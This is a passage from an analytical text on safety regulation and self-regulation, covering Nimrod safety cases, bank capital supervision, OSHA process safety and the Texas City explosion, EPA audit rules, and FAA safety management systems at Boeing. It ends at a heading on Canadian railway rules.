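By the time a company writes a safety case, it usually wants to go ahead with the operation. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook the rest. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister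 who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. The contractor had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but as shorter "risk cases" that people who operate the equipment could understand and use. Leveson proposed that analysts look for ways a system could cause harm, and a regulator can require this by making the operator include the evidence against its own conclusion. A written argument also gives a sceptical assessor specific assumptions to challenge, but the assessor needs the skill and independence to do so. The Ministry of Defence both operated the Nimrod aircraft and accepted its safety case.

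### Small food businesses

A café owner may have nobody to consult, whereas an oil company can hire engineers to write a safety case. In *Enforced Self-Regulation, Prescription and Conceptions of Compliance within Small Businesses* (2005), Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp found that many British food businesses did not work out for themselves what the law required. Owners waited for an inspector to tell them what to do and believed they were complying once they had done it.

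This undermines the assumption that the firm knows best. A café owner knows the kitchen better than any inspector, but may know much less about how bacteria grow. If owners wait for instructions, a management-based rule becomes a prescriptive one that the inspector delivers in person, and a hazard that appears after one visit may go unnoticed until the next.

Britain's Food Standards Agency produced a pack for small caterers called *Safer food, better business*, which contains ready-made procedures and a diary for recording checks. It resembles the model safety policies that officials had reluctantly published for small employers. Such a pack can give a café sensible rules at little cost, but the agency, rather than the café, then does most of the hazard analysis. This may not matter for common dangers such as undercooked chicken, since kitchens are similar enough for one instruction to suit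 most of them.

### Investment banks before 2008

Large investment banks had the expertise that a café lacks. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, created a voluntary programme for them called Consolidated Supervised Entities. Banks that joined could replace the conventional capital requirement (the minimum cushion a firm must hold against losses) with one based on their own risk analysis. Ford writes that the SEC did this after an "urgent plea" from the banks.

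A bank that estimates its risks as low can hold less capital and do more business, so it benefits from an optimistic model. Such a model can be produced honestly, because one built on years of rising house prices will tend to understate the losses from a fall. The SEC was poorly placed to challenge the banks' figures because it had only seven staff overseeing five major firms, and the division responsible had no executive director. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, other banks had bought or agreed to buy Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch, and the SEC had ended the programme.

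How much the programme contributed to these failures is uncertain. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that some of the five firms had more debt relative to their capital in 1998 than in 2006. Ford also denies that the programme fairly tested Braithwaite's model. She regards it as pure self-regulation because joining was voluntary and oversight was so limited. She says that most of the regimes that permitted the crisis were not enforced self-regulation either.

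Ford attributes this to the banks' influence. Regulators had come to accept that financial markets moved too fast for detailed rules, that innovation was beneficial and that they should keep the burden on firms low. They therefore seldom asked whether a complicated new product was worth having, even though banks had designed some products to get around regulation. Broad terms such as "risk" and "compliance" also let firms decide what their duties meant in practice. Ayres and Braithwaite had wanted public interest groups to take part in regulation to counter the influence of firms, but Ford finds that regulators heard from too few dissenters during the boom.

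Julia Black, a scholar of regulation at the London School of Economics, reached a related conclusion in *Paradoxes and Failures* (2012), arguing that regulators had relied on firms' internal controls when the firms themselves often did not understand the risks they were taking. On that account, closer contact with the banks would have helped only if supervisors could question the banks' assumptions as well as learn about them. British supervisors often lacked both the contact and the capacity to do this. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, reviewed its own supervision of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that needed emergency support in 2007. Ford notes that the reasons it gave for its failure included too few staff, very high turnover among those supervising the bank and little direct contact with the bank's executives.

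## Process safety management in American chemical plants

The regulator of American refineries and chemical plants has also had few staff and little direct contact with them. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has required plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to run a safety management system, which American law calls process safety management (PSM). A firm may start work without anyone approving its system, and it may audit the system itself.

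### Origin and scope

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In October 1989 flammable gas escaped during maintenance at a Phillips Petroleum plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, and the explosion killed more than 20 workers. OSHA's *Process Safety Management*, a guide for employers, lists both accidents among the reasons for the standard.

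OSHA proposed the standard in July 1990. That November, Congress passed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required OSHA to adopt such a standard and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a companion rule to protect people outside the plant. The same amendments created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, usually called the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone or make rules. OSHA issued its final rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, in February 1992.

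The standard covers any process that holds more than a set quantity of one of over 130 listed chemicals. For methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal, the threshold is 250 pounds (113 kg). It also covers processes with 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or liquid. Retail sites, oil and gas drilling and remote sites without permanent staff are exempt. Flammable liquids in unpressurised, unrefrigerated storage tanks are also exempt, so a petrol tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield could fall outside the standard.

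### One change and the 14 elements

Suppose a chemical plant wants to fit a larger pump, which would send 50% more flammable liquid into a distillation tower. Nearly all of the standard's 14 elements are relevant to this change.

The engineers first need to know what the tower can withstand. The employer must keep written *process safety information* on its chemicals, operating limits and equipment, including the capacity of the relief valve that opens if the pressure gets too high. It must also have a *process hazard analysis*, in which a team works through what could go wrong, and update it at least every five years. The team must include someone with experience of that process. Under *employee participation*, the employer must consult workers and give them access to the analysis. The *trade secrets* element prevents a manager from withholding a chemical's composition from the people studying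 its hazards.

A pump of a different size is not a like-for-like replacement, so the plant must follow its written procedure for *management of change*. Before the work starts, managers must consider the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The standard does not demand a new hazard analysis for every change, but the engineers can hardly judge the effect on safety without some analysis. If the old pump would overfill the tower in 30 minutes, the new one would do so in 20, leaving operators less time to notice. The relief valve may also be too small for the higher flow. A good review would lead the plant to fit a larger valve, or a device that stops the pump when the level gets too high.

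Installing the pump involves several more elements. The plant must check the safety record of the *contractors* it hires and tell them about the hazards. Welders need a *hot work permit*. Under *mechanical integrity*, the plant must make sure the new equipment suits its purpose, then inspect and test it at appropriate intervals. Managers must also revise the *operating procedures* and provide *training* for the operators.

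Before the tower restarts, staff must carry out a *pre-startup safety review* to confirm that the installation matches the design, the procedures are ready and the operators are trained. If the relief valve is still on order, the review should stop the restart.

Of the three remaining elements, *emergency planning and response* prepares staff for a leak. If the tower nearly overflows a month later and could have caused a catastrophe, the employer must begin an *incident investigation* within 48 hours. At least every three years, the employer must also carry out a *compliance audit* and certify that it has done so. An auditor could look for a signed form for the pump change, or could recalculate whether the relief valve is large enough. The second check is closer to an effectiveness audit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) gives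 some support for it by requiring the audit to verify that procedures "are adequate and are being followed".

### Differences from Braithwaite's model

The PSM standard resembles enforced self-regulation in that a firm must follow the procedures it writes, and OSHA can cite it if it does not. But OSHA does not approve those procedures first. The audit team needs only one person who knows the process, and that person can be a plant employee. The audit report stays in the company's files unless OSHA asks for it, and no internal compliance director has to tell OSHA when managers overrule safety staff. A plant can therefore change a pump without waiting months for official approval, but if its engineers misjudge the relief valve, people outside the plant may not find out until the valve fails.

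EPA's Risk Management Program, which dates from 1996, requires much the same preventive work for the most hazardous processes. It also requires an estimate of how far a worst-case release could spread, a five-year accident history and coordination with local emergency services. The firm files a summary, called a risk management plan, with EPA. Filing makes the firm's hazards more visible to the government, but EPA does not have to approve the plan before the plant can operate.

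| | Braithwaite's model | OSHA's standard | EPA's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Any regulated risk | Workers | Neighbours and the environment |
| Approval before work begins | The state approves the firm's rules | None | None, but the firm files a plan |
| Regular checks | An internal unit with a duty to report when managers overrule it | An audit every three years, which the firm may do itself | The same, with outside auditors after some accidents under a 2024 rule not yet in force for firms |

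### Texas City

The OSHA standard covered BP's refinery at Texas City, where an accident in March 2005 killed 15 people and, by the Chemical Safety Board's count, injured 180. Before the accident, the refinery had the main procedures in writing, and its injury figures were improving.

The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written instructions. A faulty level gauge showed the level falling while the tower filled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid then poured through the relief valves into an old drum whose stack opened straight into the air. It spurted from the top and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. Contractors working on another part of the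 refinery were in temporary trailers, one only 121 feet (37 metres) from the drum. All 15 people who died were in or near the trailers.

Several PSM elements should have interrupted this sequence. BP's policy required a pre-startup safety review, which included confirming that nonessential staff had left the area. The coordinator responsible did not know that the policy applied, so nobody carried out the review. Technicians did not have time to test all the instruments before the restart, but a supervisor initialled the procedure to indicate that they had. An auditor who read only the forms would therefore have thought the restart better prepared than it was. The Chemical Safety Board found a "check the box" mentality at the refinery, in which staff signed off on requirements they had not met.

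In the five years before the accident, operators had often let the level in the tower rise too high during start-ups, but managers had not investigated these events as near misses. The operators were probably exhausted, since some had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The OSHA standard did not limit working hours or expressly require a management of change review when a company cut staff or reorganised a department. The Board recommended that OSHA add a requirement for such reviews.

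The Board traced these failures to senior management. According to CBS News, BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries soon after it acquired Texas City through its merger with Amoco in 1998. The Board blamed cost-cutting by both companies for leaving the refinery vulnerable. However, CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reports that the Baker Panel, led by James Baker, found no evidence that BP had intentionally skimped on safety to save money. The two findings are compatible, because across-the-board cuts can weaken maintenance even when executives don't intend them to, and the effect on the equipment matters more to a regulator than the intention.

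The Board found that many surveys, studies and audits had identified serious problems at BP's Texas City refinery, but that managers had typically done too little about them, and too late. The Baker Panel saw the same pattern across BP's American refineries. It also criticised the auditors for checking mainly that BP had the management systems the law required, and much less whether those systems were making the refineries safer. The panel thought that BP relied too heavily on internal auditors. It recommended a better audit system and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years.

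These findings are strong evidence that a firm can meet much of the standard on paper and still be dangerous. However, investigators looked this closely only after a disaster, as at Buncefield.

### OSHA's inspections before and after 2005

OSHA could have found some of these problems itself. In 1992 it cited the refinery for a similar drum that released flammable material into the open air, but it dropped the citation in a settlement, and the refinery kept using such drums. The Board found that OSHA had made only one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998. OSHA's other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals.

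OSHA chose many of its targets by their injury rates, the same misleading measure that BP relied on. According to the Board's report, as quoted in EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), this had "resulted in reduced attention to preventing less-frequent but catastrophic process safety incidents". OSHA's enforcement director, Richard Fairfax, replied that the agency had tried hard to send its resources where it thought they were needed.

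In June 2007 OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections. Instead of waiting for accidents, it scheduled nearly all the visits itself, and inspectors worked from set lists of questions about the plant's equipment and procedures. OSHA (2012) published the results after the last inspections:

| Type of inspection | Average citations | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety inspections before 2007 | 2.3 | $2,950 |
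| Refinery programme, 2007–2011 | 11.2 | $76,800 |
| Parallel programme for chemical plants | 8.4 | $31,600 |

OSHA described compliance at the refineries as highly uneven. Mechanical integrity accounted for 198 citations, almost a fifth of the total, and process safety information for 177. A plant with faults in both areas may be running worn equipment without accurate records of what that equipment can withstand.

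Each refinery inspection took OSHA about 1,000 hours, roughly half a year's work for one person, and a longer search will find more, so the higher figures do not show that refineries had become five times worse. They do show that OSHA's earlier inspections had probably missed a great deal, and that 15 years of legal duties had not produced working systems throughout the industry. In 2009 OSHA wrote to the managers of more than 100 refineries about the problems. Its acting head, Jordan Barab, said that inspectors were "repeatedly seeing the same problems", according to ISHN's *OSHA issues letters to oil refineries stressing process safety*. In its instructions for chemical plant inspections, OSHA also warned that large plants typically had extensive documents but had not put them into practice adequately, and it told inspectors to compare the documents with what the plants actually did.

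BP's refineries at Texas City and Toledo, Ohio, stood out, with 862 citations between June 2007 and February 2010, of which OSHA classed 829 as wilful. ISHN's *Two BP refineries account for 97 percent of willful violations* based these figures on government records. They somewhat exaggerate the contrast with other refineries, because OSHA can count every instance of a fault as a separate violation and was following up earlier cases at both sites. But BP had already promised to correct some of the faults. After the 2005 accident, it had paid a $21 million penalty and agreed to repairs at Texas City. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in penalties, mostly because it found that BP had not completed the repairs.

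The Toledo refinery shows a different limit of enforcement. BP settled a case with OSHA there in 2007, and inspectors who returned in 2009 found that it had done what it promised. They also alleged 42 wilful violations, many involving inadequate pressure relief (Claims Journal, 2010). BP had corrected the faults on OSHA's list without finding or fixing similar dangers elsewhere in the plant, which is the job of a safety management system. In September 2022, naphtha released at the refinery caught fire and killed two workers. The Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident to Texas City. It is hard to link the deaths to the violations alleged in 2009, because more than a decade separates them.

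OSHA merged its refinery programme into its chemical plant programme in 2017, but scheduled inspections continued.

### The dispute over outside auditors

EPA has twice tried to make some firms hire independent auditors. It adopted the requirement in 2017, with compliance due in 2021, but repealed it in 2019 under the first Trump administration. The Biden administration restored it in March 2024 as part of the Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention rule. A plant that had a reportable accident would need an outside audit and a root-cause investigation. The rule also gave workers more say over how managers respond to hazard analyses, and the authority to stop dangerous work. Firms have until 10 May 2027 to comply with these parts, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

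EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and on 24 February 2026 it proposed to undo most of it. The agency proposed either dropping the requirement for outside audits or limiting it to plants with two reportable accidents in five years and ending it after ten years. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that few plants have had even one reportable accident, so the second option would cover very few. Employers would still need a written plan for worker participation and would have to tell workers about it each year, but the proposal would remove the new authority to stop work.

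The proposal was not yet law in early autumn 2026. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote on 7 August that it expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026), and the environmental law group Earthjustice was still describing the changes as proposals on 24 September.

Industry groups argue that outside audits are expensive and repeat work that firms already do for OSHA. They also say that few auditors are both independent and familiar with a particular process, and that an outsider may miss hazards that the plant's own engineers would recognise. The last objection is serious, but the 2024 rule allowed plant staff to join an audit team as long as an independent auditor led it. The team could then combine the engineers' knowledge with a leader whose career did not depend on the plant manager. At Texas City, BP's staff often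 knew about the problems, but the company failed to act.

An outside auditor would not necessarily have changed that, because BP could have ignored an independent report too, or received a lenient one from an auditor it was paying. Researchers have since tested the second problem in field experiments. The EPA rule was meant to reduce both risks. It restricted auditors' other business with the firm and required the firm to send the audit report to its board of directors, respond to each finding and set a schedule for corrections.

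EPA argues more broadly that the older rules were already working. Mondaq's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* reports that reportable accidents fell 45%, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The decline is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether outside audits would have prevented some of the remaining 81, and a small leak counts the same as a disaster in these totals. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts 113 deaths in more than 2,800 incidents at regulated sites since 2004. That is a large harm, but the total doesn't establish that the 2024 rule would have reduced it.

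EPA also says it wants to remove duties when there may be no data to show that they would reduce accidental releases. Firms have never had to comply with the general duty to hire outside auditors, because EPA repealed the 2017 version before its compliance date and the 2024 version does not yet apply. There can therefore be no direct evidence of how the duty affects accidents. The National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) points out that EPA does impose outside audits in some settlements with individual firms. The later records of those firms might offer a partial test.

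The Office of Management and Budget lists savings of about $235 million to $242 million a year for the whole proposal. This includes savings from repealing a costly requirement that some existing refineries and chemical plants study safer technologies, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of the audits alone.

### OSHA's standard and the Chemical Safety Board in 2026

OSHA's standard has changed much less than EPA's. After an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, OSHA asked for comments on a possible revision. It consulted small businesses in 2016 and held a public meeting in 2022, but had not proposed a new rule by the start of 2025. The standard, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, was still in force on 13 August 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. EPA presents its proposal as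 a return to consistency with OSHA's standard, which was largely written in 1992. California, by contrast, requires its refineries to assess their safety culture.

The Chemical Safety Board opposed EPA's proposal in a letter of 5 May 2026, calling it "a significant step backward", according to Safety+Health's *EPA's proposed chemical safety revisions would 'hinder' good practices, safety board says*. The Board had only two members by May 2026, compared with the five who voted on the Texas City report in 2007, and the White House wanted to end its funding for the second year running. The administration argued that the Board duplicated the work of EPA and OSHA.

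The agencies' work overlaps somewhat, since all three may send people to the same accident. On 26 May 2026 a tank ruptured at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people, and the Board opened an investigation within a day. But enforcement agencies mainly look for breaches of existing rules. Barab, the former OSHA official, said in WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026) that the Board can examine causes that no rule covers, such as fatigue or poor safety culture. The Board can also criticise the regulators. After Texas City it published a detailed account of OSHA's missed inspections, which OSHA would have had less reason to publish itself.

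The Board costs about $14 million a year. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee considered cutting this to $8.2 million, then approved $14 million for 2027. The full House, the Senate and the president still had to approve the money.

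## Safety management systems in American aviation

Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires each American airline to name a single executive who controls the money and the staff and who answers for safety. OSHA's equivalent standard for chemicals places its duties on "the employer" and leaves the company to decide which manager will carry them out. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, issued Part 5 for airlines in 2015 and extended it in 2024 to charter and air tour operators and some manufacturers.

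### The four components

Part 5, as the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* reproduces it, divides an SMS into safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

In its safety policy, the firm states its objectives, promises the resources to meet them, tells employees what to report and defines the conduct it will punish. The accountable executive, who signs the policy, must have final authority over the operation and control its budget and staffing, and cannot pass the role to a contractor. At Buncefield, the supervisors who knew about the sticking gauge did not control spending, and the people who did control it did not understand the problem. Part 5 is meant to close this gap by requiring managers to report regularly to the accountable executive on how well the system is working, though it cannot guarantee that they report bad news.

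Safety risk management applies to new or changed equipment, new procedures and any hazard the firm finds through monitoring. Staff assess how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, then choose a control. Before using it, they must judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. Part 5 sets no numerical limit, so the firm defines its own method for deciding what is acceptable.

For safety assurance, the firm monitors and audits its operations, investigates incidents and runs a confidential reporting system. It must also evaluate whether its controls work, so this part of the rule is closer to an effectiveness audit than OSHA's three-yearly compliance audit is. Safety promotion covers training and communication, including telling staff why a procedure has changed.

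The system need only cover aviation safety. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which explains the latest rule, makes clear that a firm may leave out slips and falls on its own premises. This narrow scope makes it harder to mistake a low injury rate for safe operations, as BP did.

Since 2024 the safety policy has also had to include a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), a trade group, objected that a company's highest priority is to stay in business by maximising profit, balanced against appropriate control of risk. The FAA replied that safety must not be compromised when it conflicts with other considerations, but it also accepted that flying always carries some risk and that firms should reduce it to acceptable levels. An airline could put safety above everything else only by not flying,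 so the code gives managers little help in deciding how much delay or expense a precaution is worth. They have to decide that using the firm's own method for judging acceptable risk.

### From a hazard report to a new route

The FAA illustrates the process with an imaginary air-tour company that has two helicopters and four pilots and flies within 25 nautical miles (46 km) of its home airport. After a flight, one pilot reports a new, unmarked power line across a canyon on the tour route.

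Staff call the power company and learn that the line is half an inch (13 mm) thick and that nobody knows when the markers will arrive. They record this in a notebook. Hitting the line would be catastrophic, and a collision is likely because the route passes through that spot, so they judge the risk unacceptable and plan a detour. Before adopting it, they discuss it with colleagues or other operators, since a detour could bring new hazards. The helicopter company then gives each pilot a memo about the power line and the new route, and checks the helicopters' flight paths to make sure pilots follow it.

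This is an easy case, because anyone can see the danger, the detour is a small burden and the owner probably works a few steps from the pilots. In the FAA's other example, a factory builds aircraft with a badly calibrated tool. Airline pilots notice minor but repeated problems with the flight controls, which the airline reports to the manufacturer. The manufacturer traces the fault to the tool and sends maintenance instructions to every operator whose aircraft may have it. Since 2024, Part 5 has required a firm that finds a hazard to notify other companies that could address it. But the manufacturer still has to accept that its factory may be at fault and pay to fix the problem.

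### Confidential reporting

Both examples depend on a pilot being willing to speak up. Part 5 requires a system in which employees can report hazards, incidents and concerns without fear of reprisal. Under a confidential system, the staff who handle a report know who made it but protect that person's identity. The FAA also allows anonymous reports, but notes that investigators cannot easily ask an unknown reporter follow-up questions.

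In aviation, a "just culture" is one that protects employees who report their mistakes but still allows the firm to discipline those who wilfully disregard its procedures. A mechanic who reports forgetting to tighten a fitting should not be punished for reporting it, whereas one who routinely skips the check to leave early might be. Some airlines run their reporting through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), under an agreement with the FAA that covers particular groups of employees.

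Confidentiality is harder to maintain in a small company. If a company has only four pilots, the owner can often guess who complained. The FAA acknowledged this but kept the requirement, exempting only certain operators whose single pilot does all the safety work.

A manufacturer that both designs and builds an aircraft must also send the FAA a summary of its employees' reports every six months. Several companies and trade groups warned that employees might keep quiet if they thought the regulator would scrutinise them. The summaries give the FAA regular information that OSHA does not get from chemical plants, but a short summary could mean either that the factory is well run or that its employees are afraid to report problems.

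### From airlines to manufacturers

The FAA began a voluntary SMS project, mainly for airlines, in 2007. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. In August 2010, Congress passed an airline safety act that directed the FAA to require every airline to have an SMS. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, published its own requirements as Annex 19 in 2013. Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have also worked to align their rules with ICAO's. The FAA modelled its SMS rule, Part 5, on the ICAO framework, and by 2018 every American airline had an SMS that the FAA considered acceptable.

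Manufacturers were not required to have a safety management system (SMS) when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to require one at companies that both design and build aircraft, engines or propellers. The FAA's rule of April 2024 did this and also covered, by NBAA's (2024) count, almost 1,850 charter operators and more than 700 air-tour providers. It excluded repair stations and firms that make only parts. Some commenters thought this left a gap where those firms make safety-critical components.

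To justify the extension, the FAA examined 248 charter and air-tour accidents from 2015 to 2019, which killed 137 people. It thought an SMS could have mitigated 39 of them, all of which involved deaths or serious injuries. The agency made this judgement in hindsight, about a rule it wanted to adopt. One commenter argued that the accident descriptions did not show that an SMS would have prevented any of the crashes involving one-person operators. The FAA described the reports of benefits from its voluntary programme as anecdotal. It estimated that setting up and running the new systems would cost $47.4 million a year, but did not estimate the benefits or the cost of fixing the hazards that firms would find.

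The deadlines had not changed when the eCFR reproduced Part 5 in August 2026:

| Existing firms | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Revise their SMS to meet the 2024 requirements | 28 May 2025 |
| Charter operators and air tours | Run an SMS and send the FAA a declaration of compliance | 28 May 2027 |
| Manufacturers covered by the rule | Submit a plan for setting up an SMS | 28 November 2024 |
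| Manufacturers covered by the rule | Have the SMS in operation | 28 May 2027 |

Congress had wanted manufacturers to adopt their systems by 27 December 2024, so the FAA's final deadline comes 29 months later.

### Accepting a system and approving a design

The FAA checks these systems differently depending on the type of company. It approves a manufacturer's plan for setting up an SMS. A charter company that was already flying only declares that it complies, and inspectors check this during routine visits. The FAA proposed that airlines submit their 2024 SMS revisions for acceptance, but dropped the idea and left those to routine inspection too. All of these companies must show the FAA evidence of compliance on request.

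The FAA issues a type certificate, its approval of an aircraft's design, when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed, performs properly and meets minimum standards. When it accepts an SMS, it finds only that the company has procedures that satisfy Part 5, and the company does not have to show that a particular wing or door is safe. For the same reason, accepting an SMS is weaker than accepting an offshore safety case, which concerns a specific platform.

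The FAA also relies on manufacturers for much of its work on designs. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company's own employees can make technical findings and issue certificates on the agency's behalf. Boeing has more than 1,000 people in its ODA unit. The law treats them as separate from Boeing when they act for the FAA, but Boeing pays their salaries.

Commenters on the 2024 rule doubted that the FAA had enough inspectors to oversee the new systems. They also complained that inspectors lacked training in SMS and interpreted guidance inconsistently. The FAA answered that it was training its staff and had updated their instructions.

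### Boeing's voluntary system

Boeing was slow to adopt an SMS. When the FAA asked the industry about a possible rule in 2009, Boeing replied that it supported the principles but that the benefits to its own safety and compliance were "expected to be small". It wanted firms to adopt such systems voluntarily and regulators to leave its existing safety processes alone. In a settlement with the FAA in December 2015, Boeing pledged to implement an SMS, but the system was still under development when the second 737 MAX crashed in 2019. The FAA accepted the SMS of Boeing's commercial aircraft business in 2020.

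This chronology comes from the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which a panel of outside and government experts completed in February 2024. Congress ordered the review in the same 2020 act. Starting in March 2023, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and interviewed over 250 people at Boeing and the FAA.

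The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, so the FAA's acceptance in 2020 was probably sound as a judgement about procedures. But many employees showed no knowledge of the company's safety culture programme, and the procedures did not make clear to the average employee what to do. Boeing revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the change only as a "Major Rewrite". It measured training by counting who finished the course, without testing what they had learned. Senior managers told the panel that the whole company was committed to safety, but the panel did not find objective evidence of this in the documents, surveys and interviews.

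Most of the employees interviewed had a poor grasp of the terms "just culture" and "reporting culture", though some could describe daily tasks that fitted them. Knowing the terms matters less than stopping the line to report a bad part. The findings on retaliation are harder to discount. Employees, including people in the ODA unit, doubted that the reporting systems would protect them. Boeing had reorganised the unit to make it more independent, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel also learned that managers with power over an employee's pay and promotion might be assigned to investigate safety reports.

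Executives had their own incentives. Product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus award for 2022.

The panel rarely reported how many people held each view, and confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of its report. But it did most of its work before the next serious accident, without the hindsight that the Buncefield and Texas City investigators had.

### The missing bolts

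Minutes after Alaska Airlines flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 9. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines or manufacturers, reported in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* that eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

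Boeing workers had removed the four bolts that secured the door plug so they could open it for a repair during assembly, and they never put them back. Boeing's procedures allowed only certain technicians to open or close a door plug, and none of them was at work when somebody closed this one. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that nobody recorded the job, so no inspector checked it. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, criticised Boeing for relying on one person to file a record.

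At Texas City, a supervisor had initialled checks that nobody had finished. At Boeing, there was no form to sign, so an auditor who reviewed only the removal records would have seen nothing wrong. The auditor could have found the gap by comparing those records with the repair log, since a repair that requires opening the plug should have a matching removal record.

Alaska Airlines received the aircraft in October 2023, about three years after the FAA accepted Boeing's SMS. The accident shows that a factory with an accepted system could still have a serious gap in how it controlled its work. Nobody knows how many other mistakes the system caught, so one accident cannot show that it was useless. The NTSB also blamed ineffective FAA inspections and audits (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

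The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends an independent review of safety culture at Boeing's commercial aircraft business. The board wants Boeing to use the results to develop the SMS that Part 5 will require and to make it part of the company's wider quality system. Boeing employees had told the earlier panel that the SMS should run in parallel with existing safety systems and not disturb them, much as the company had argued in 2009. The FAA (2026) rejects that arrangement in its June guidance for inspectors, which says a firm should build its SMS into the way it already runs its business.

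In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (September 2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and committed to tracking each one to completion. Homendy said in June 2025 that Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, had made many safety improvements but had more to do, according to OPB (2025). A list of completed recommendations would not show whether employees now trust the reporting system, but the FAA could find out by repeating the panel's interviews.

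### Why an SMS may suit airlines better

Several features of the airline industry could make it a better setting for an SMS than Boeing's factories or an oil refinery. Airlines' safety record alone does not establish this, because commercial aviation accidents had been falling for decades and few studies have isolated the effect of an SMS on accident rates.

Airlines repeat the same operations very often, so they can learn from small incidents. Suppose an airline makes 500 landings a day and one in 5,000 is dangerously hard. It will record about three hard landings a month. If the rate rises to one in 1,000, it will record about 15 a month, and managers should notice within weeks. Petrol tank overflows are too rare to track in this way. Counting minor incidents helps prevent crashes only if the two have the same causes. The FAA maintains that they often do, and gives the example of near misses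 and mid-air collisions. A tour company with two helicopters will make too few flights to find many patterns in its own incidents.

Sharing reports could make up for this. If one airline's pilots find a landing unexpectedly difficult, their warning can help every airline that uses the airport. The law requires firms to notify other firms, but how much safety this adds is conjecture. Airlines may also share information more willingly because a crash at one of them frightens passengers away from all of them, but this too is conjecture.

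Pilots also hold their own licences and travel in the aircraft they fly, so they may be more willing than factory workers to refuse an unsafe order. But Boeing's experience suggests caution about relying on professional status. Members of its ODA unit had legal independence when they acted for the FAA, and some still doubted they could report a problem safely.

The FAA has strong powers, since a company cannot run an airline or build airliners for sale without its permission. It is less certain that the agency has the people and skill to use those powers well. It has overseen airlines' safety management systems since 2015, but its inspectors' years of visits to Boeing did not prevent the door plug from coming off.

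## Canada's railway safety management rules and the Lac-Mégantic disaster

Canada began requiring railways to run safety management systems in 2001, 14 years before the United States required them of airlines. On 6 July 2013 an unattended oil train ran away and killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The train's operator, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), had written a safety management system in 2002 but did not start using it until 2010. Transport Canada, the federal department that regulates railways, had seldom checked the railway's system.

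The main source for these events is *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign fault or legal liability.

### The 2001 regulations

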